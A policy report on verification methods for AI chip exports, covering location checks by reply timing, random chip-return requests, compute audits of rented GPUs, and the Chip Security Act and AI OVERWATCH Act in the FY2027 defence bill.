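Better checks after a sale could allow lighter rules before it. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ten methods that they think the government could introduce within about a year. They rate the methods' effectiveness using their own judgement rather than trials.

| Method | What it can detect | What the checker must trust | Rating |
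|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Shipments that don't match the licence | Papers that a seller could forge | Low |
| On-site inspection | Missing chips | That the servers on display are real | High |
| Fixed cameras in the data centre | Chips that someone removes | The cameras and the video feed | Medium |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Missing chips | That the video is live and unaltered | Medium |
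| Random requests to return a chip | Chips the owner cannot produce | The register of serial numbers, and that the chip is not a relabelled substitute | High |
| Timing a chip's replies | Chips running in the wrong place | The chip's secret key and the servers that time it | High |
| Deeper customer checks | Hidden owners and blacklisted buyers | Company registers and databases | Medium |
| Audits of customer checks | Sellers that skip the checks | Sellers' reports of which customers need them | Medium |
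| Comparing use with line of business | Orders that make no sense for the buyer | Public records, which a front company can match | Low |
| Audits of rented compute | Customers using more than the rules allow | Cloud companies' logs and bills | Medium |

Timing is the most promising for its price. A server in a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the reply takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

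maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China.

A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away, which should prompt an inspection. Making a chip look closer is harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a fast private line could fool a system that judges distance by ordinary internet delays. A strict limit based on the speed of light would prevent this, but it needs timing servers close to the data centres, because ordinary traffic takes longer routes. Someone who extracted a chip's key could also have a small computer in Singapore reply on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen.

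The method works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it cannot track chips while they are being shipped. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is less than the cost of a 62-day wait for the $1.13 billion licence in the example above.

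Random returns need less technology. BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a US embassy or consulate. If a share f of the chips has disappeared and BIS asks for n of them, its chance of choosing at least one missing chip is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Nvidia could not account for about 37% of the GPUs that Megaspeed had reportedly imported. If those chips had left, a request for ten chips would have had a 99% chance of exposing the problem. If only 1% had left, BIS would need to request about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of catching a missing one. A smuggler might also fly a few chips back in time to meet a request, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring owners to use an established courier.

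On-site inspections remain necessary when something looks wrong. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, across all controlled products. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that the equipment runs, because the dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried serial-number stickers. They also recommend letting accredited private auditors do much of the work, which would reduce the workload of BIS's staff but require a new system for choosing and supervising the auditors.

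Location checks reveal nothing about who is using a chip. A GPU in Malaysia passes the timing test whether its user is a local bank or a front for the Chinese military. For rented chips, the better tool is an audit of the compute each customer receives:

total operations = peak operations per second × share of peak used × seconds × number of chips

A customer that runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their 8-bit peak would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, roughly half of what Moonshot needed to train Kimi K2 Thinking. BIS could use such totals to enforce its November 2026 rule if cloud companies shared them.

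The methods therefore suit some destinations better than others. In Malaysia or Brazil, where BIS mainly fears that chips will be sent on to China or rented by Chinese companies, timing checks and compute audits could replace many individual licences. In China, the concern is the buyer, who could keep a chip where the licence requires and still use it to train a model for the People's Liberation Army. Location checks can therefore support a licence there but cannot replace it.

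### The Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress may soon require some of these checks. The Chip Security Act would make exporters fit advanced AI chips with a way to verify their location. Exporters would also have to tell the government if chips are diverted or tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42–0 in March 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored the Senate bill.

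The committee's version gave Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips and let it choose the kind, from software to "periodic on-site audits". In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects that an inspection on a predictable schedule gives a company time to hide what it has done. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest this is a serious problem. The requirement would also do little about chips already in China, because it would apply when chips cross a border or change hands.

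Industry groups tried to keep the bill out of the NDAA. In a September letter to congressional leaders, led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, they argued that even the impression of more US government control over American technology was harmful. The worry is reasonable, because foreign buyers may fear that a chip that can report its location can do other things too. China's internet regulator raised similar suspicions about the H20 in 2025. A timing check needs only a signed reply, not access to the customer's data, but buyers would have to be convinced of this.

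The bill's location checks would lower the cost of licensing only if BIS dropped another requirement in return, such as individual licences for data centres that pass the checks. Otherwise, they would just add to the existing requirements.

By contrast, the AI OVERWATCH Act would leave less to officials' judgement. If it became law in December 2026, its ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern would last until at least June 2028. Sellers and buyers would know where they stood during that time, but the ban would also block any harmless sales. For weaker chips, the April version would require 30 days' notice to Congress, which would give lawmakers a chance to object but lengthen a process that companies already find too slow.

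Both bills are in the negotiated December text of the defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld report that the text would also require Commerce to license remote access to AI chips, which would give BIS's November rule a firmer legal basis. A third measure, the MATCH Act, would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Negotiators softened it, but Chris McGuire said it would still ban the use of American technology in several important tools that companies may currently sell to China.

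The House had passed its own version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), so the narrow margin is weak evidence of how much support chip controls have. The chip measures got into the December text after Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to them. The Business Times expected Congress to pass them within days, but as of 9 December neither chamber had voted on the negotiated bill, which would also need the President's signature.
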